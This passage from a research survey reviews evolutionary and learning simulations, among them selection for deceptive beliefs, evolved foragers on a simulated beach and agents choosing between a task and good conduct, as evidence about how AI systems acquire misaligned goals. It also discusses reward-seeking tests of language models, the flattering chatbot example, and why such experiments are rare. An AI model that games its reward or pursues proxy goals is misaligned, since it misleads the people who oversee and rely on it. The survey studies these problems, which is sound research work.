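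When a belief's test score is unrelated to its real value, a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive. After selection, about 35 percent of the population's beliefs were deceptive, because selection had removed beliefs that looked bad and about half of those that look good do harm. When score and value matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs survived. Eicher also tried several remedies on a more complicated set of beliefs. The best remedy combined mutation, tests that adapted to common deceptive beliefs, and evaluators who became better at recognizing real value. It cut the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points without lowering test scores.

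Eicher ran each setting at least 50 times and corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes the study more careful than most of those above. But the models never learn, and the program assigns their values directly, so the simulation can't show how a learner acquires a goal. It is closer to the example of the flattering chatbot, where the score itself is flawed, than to that of the human who uses contraception.

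The other near miss is the study of large simulated worlds by Bejjani and researchers at the Kempner Institute, a Harvard center that studies natural and artificial intelligence. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes the work for the institute's readers. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents, each with its own small network. Agents collected water, energy and a building material called biomass, and reproduced when they had enough.

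On a simulated beach, agents that wandered inland died of thirst and left their biomass there. Agents with a compass eventually evolved to walk inland, eat these remains and return to the water, while those without one rarely did. The researchers didn't test whether the agents wanted the biomass. A fixed rule such as "walk east when full of water and west when thirsty" might produce the same trips.

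The agents receive no reward and don't learn during their lives. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, said that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation". The study is therefore a large version of neuroevolution, one of the four cells in the comparison of selection and gradients. Researchers can also replace the simulator's evolutionary method with reinforcement learning or another update rule while keeping the same world, so they could use it to run some of the missing cells.

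*Alignment by Socialization* does include learning. Its agents choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the other 20, and agents that choose the unrewarded action leave no copies. An agent that always finishes the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, but if all its relatives do the same, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A line that splits its choices 80 to 20 grows fastest, although each member succeeds only 68 percent of the time. Agents can also learn this split from experience. The more experience they have of a human environment, the more training on tasks alone it takes to undo what they learned. The researchers measure which action the agents take, so they can't distinguish an agent that values good conduct from one that has learned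 how often it is rewarded.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Computing time was probably an obstacle when Hubinger and Barnett published their proposals in 2019. Matthews and colleagues remade a survival game to run up to 250 times as fast as the original, whose standard test allowed only a million steps. But Kanagawa and Doya's runs took only half a day each, so computing time can't explain why nobody has since tested foragers like theirs for mismatches.

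The best-supported explanation for why few such experiments have been run is that the people who build these simulations and the people who argue about AI goals mostly belong to different research communities. Kanagawa and Doya cite Singh's work on evolved rewards and decades of evolutionary robotics research, but nothing on AI alignment. Bejjani and colleagues' references are similar. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) observe that artificial life researchers have worked on agency for decades, while machine learning researchers took it up only recently because of questions about alignment and safety.

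The separation isn't complete, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a paper on flawed reward functions, cites Singh's finding that evolved reward functions often reward useful steps as well as final aims. Eicher cites Hubinger, and *Alignment by Socialization* draws on both AI safety and the economics of evolved preferences.

Each side may also doubt that toy worlds count as evidence. In 2019, one reader who welcomed Hubinger's proposals was still skeptical that the methods of the time could produce the kind of powerful learned search that worried people most. Such doubt may have stopped people from running the experiment, though this is conjecture. In the updating example above, someone who gives the simulation only a 20 percent chance of being relevant would move from 50 to 55 percent, a small change for a month of computing on 64 GPUs. Each side could also easily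 answer an unwelcome result. Yudkowsky could say that foragers are too simple to outgrow the conditions that shaped them, and Pope could say that the experimenter had built a learner no AI company would build.

A third possibility is that language models drew researchers away. Højmark and colleagues could test o3 directly for reward-seeking, without inferring anything from simulated foragers. Redwood Research also studies fitness-seeking in models that companies already use. Being able to study these models directly may make evidence from evolution seem less urgent, but there is little direct evidence that anyone dropped a simulation for this reason. Some researchers still work with mazes, including Brown and Young in 2026.

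Finally, there is fairly good evidence that researchers don't agree on what to measure. Langosco's definition of goal misgeneralization leaves open how low a score has to be to count. Kanagawa and Doya borrow a distinction from neuroscience between *liking*, *wanting* and *learning*, and match these to an agent's reward function, its policy and its estimates of future reward. Their results concern liking, whereas choice tests measure wanting. This disagreement may have kept people from running the experiment, though that is also a conjecture. Given the disagreement, a researcher who reports only the evolved reward, or only the behavior, should expect critics to say that the agents' real goal was something else.
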